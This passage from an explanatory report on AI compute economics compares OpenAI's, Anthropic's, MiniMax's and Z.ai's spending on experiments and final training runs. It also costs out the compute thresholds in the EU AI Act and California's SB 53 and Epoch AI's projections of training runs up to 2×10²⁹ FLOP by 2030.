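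More recent figures suggest that experiments now take a much larger share of the compute budget. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running models for customers. To allow for the delay between training and release, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's cost ranges, the final runs for these models cost about $450 million in total, nearly all of it for GPT-4.5. The $5 billion is about 11 times that amount, but some of it paid for work on later models, so 11 is too high a multiplier for GPT-4.5 itself. The spending figures also come from investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter.

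Epoch AI has similar breakdowns for three other companies in 2025. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before going public. Those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| Company | Period | Total spending | Research and training compute | Compute for customers | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
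| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Neither company separates final training runs from experiments in its spending figures, so a forecaster who divides a company's compute budget by the price of compute will greatly overestimate its largest run. If OpenAI had put its entire 2024 research and training budget into one run at $2 per H100-hour, that run would have used more than ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5's.

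### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers also use compute thresholds to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows the cost of reaching these thresholds at Finnveden's 2020 rate and at the rate for a B200 rented in late 2026. It also includes the 10²³ FLOP threshold that the Commission uses as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

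| Threshold | Cost at 2020 rate | Cost at late-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | $420,000 | $220,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU, high-impact capabilities) | $42 million | $22 million |
| 10²⁶ operations (California) | $420 million | $220 million |

At first, a compute threshold applies only to the largest models. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP a year before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The first known model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects over 200 such models by 2030. Grok 4 used 50 times the EU's threshold and 5 times California's.

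Models below the threshold also become more capable over time. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 to 13 months, as estimated in the previous section, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 should perform as well as one trained with 7 to 23 times as much compute in 2023. To still cover models as good as GPT-4, a threshold would now have to be about 1–3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on text took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3 percent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the 30 percent error that the Commission accepts in developers' estimates. The Commission also counts later training and the generation of private synthetic data, which probably put the model over the threshold. Outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed it. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it had to use benchmark scores to look for some of them because their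 developers hadn't disclosed enough to calculate the compute.

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a fixed dollar threshold allows larger training runs as compute gets cheaper. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the training compute also cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices when training began. A 10²⁶ FLOP run costs less than $100 million once a dollar buys more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that xAI had just reached that rate. The cost condition would then have begun to exempt models that met the compute condition.

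Rental prices can also rise, which brings smaller training runs over a dollar threshold. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on B200s would have cost $86 million at November 2025 rents and $133 million a year later, so it would have crossed a plain $100 million threshold only at the later price. The developer would also have to know which market price to use, and published indexes for the same chip can differ by a third.

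SB 53 has a revenue condition rather than a cost condition. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Chip prices don't affect this threshold, and regulators can check revenue more easily than training compute. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can train. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $183 million on compute for research and training. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, that budget would buy 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In principle, a company like Z.ai could cross the compute threshold in half a year while earning revenue at about a tenth of the annual rate that would trigger the heavier duties.

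Both laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state department has to review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### How far training runs could grow by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times as much compute as was used to train GPT-4 and 400 times as much as for Grok 4. Epoch AI considered each possible limit separately.

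| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Latency is the time data takes to pass through the model and between chips. Processing more tokens at once makes better use of each pass, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens hardly improve training. The range for data is higher than Villalobos and colleagues' 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens partly because it includes images, audio and video.

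Power is likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s and supporting equipment needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per unit of energy, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

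27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

Two years later, the estimate still looks reasonable. In November 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the trends in compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. It expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Running for 8.6 months at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a sixth of the 2030 figure. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so construction for a 2030 run would have to begin by 2028.

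Money is a harder limit to judge. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, 5.6 gigawatts would cost over $210 billion to build. Renting the compute for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $440 billion at late-2026 hourly rates, or $125 billion to $250 billion at five-year contract rates. Cotra thought no one would spend more than 1 percent of GDP, which is about $300 billion for the United States, so such a run would be close to that limit. It would cost less by 2030 if chips keep improving.

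In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing probably won't be the immediate limit, even though the largest labs' planned spending far exceeds their profits. The industry as a whole has less room to expand, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and, as Epoch AI notes, producing chips much faster would take dramatic economic changes.

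Chip production also limits how long the largest runs can grow faster than the rest of the industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. If training compute grows 5x a year and runs get 1.4x longer each year, the largest cluster has to grow 3.6x a year, so its share of new chips has to rise about 1.4x a year. That can continue for a while, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

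Whether anyone reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 also depends on how large the undisclosed runs of 2026 were. If the compute of the largest run grows 5x a year from Grok 4's release, it will reach that level in spring 2029. If growth slows to 3.6x a year in May 2027 because runs stop getting longer, it will do so in autumn 2029. But if Grok 4 was still the largest run in December 2026 and growth is 3.6x a year after that, it won't do so until the second half of 2031.
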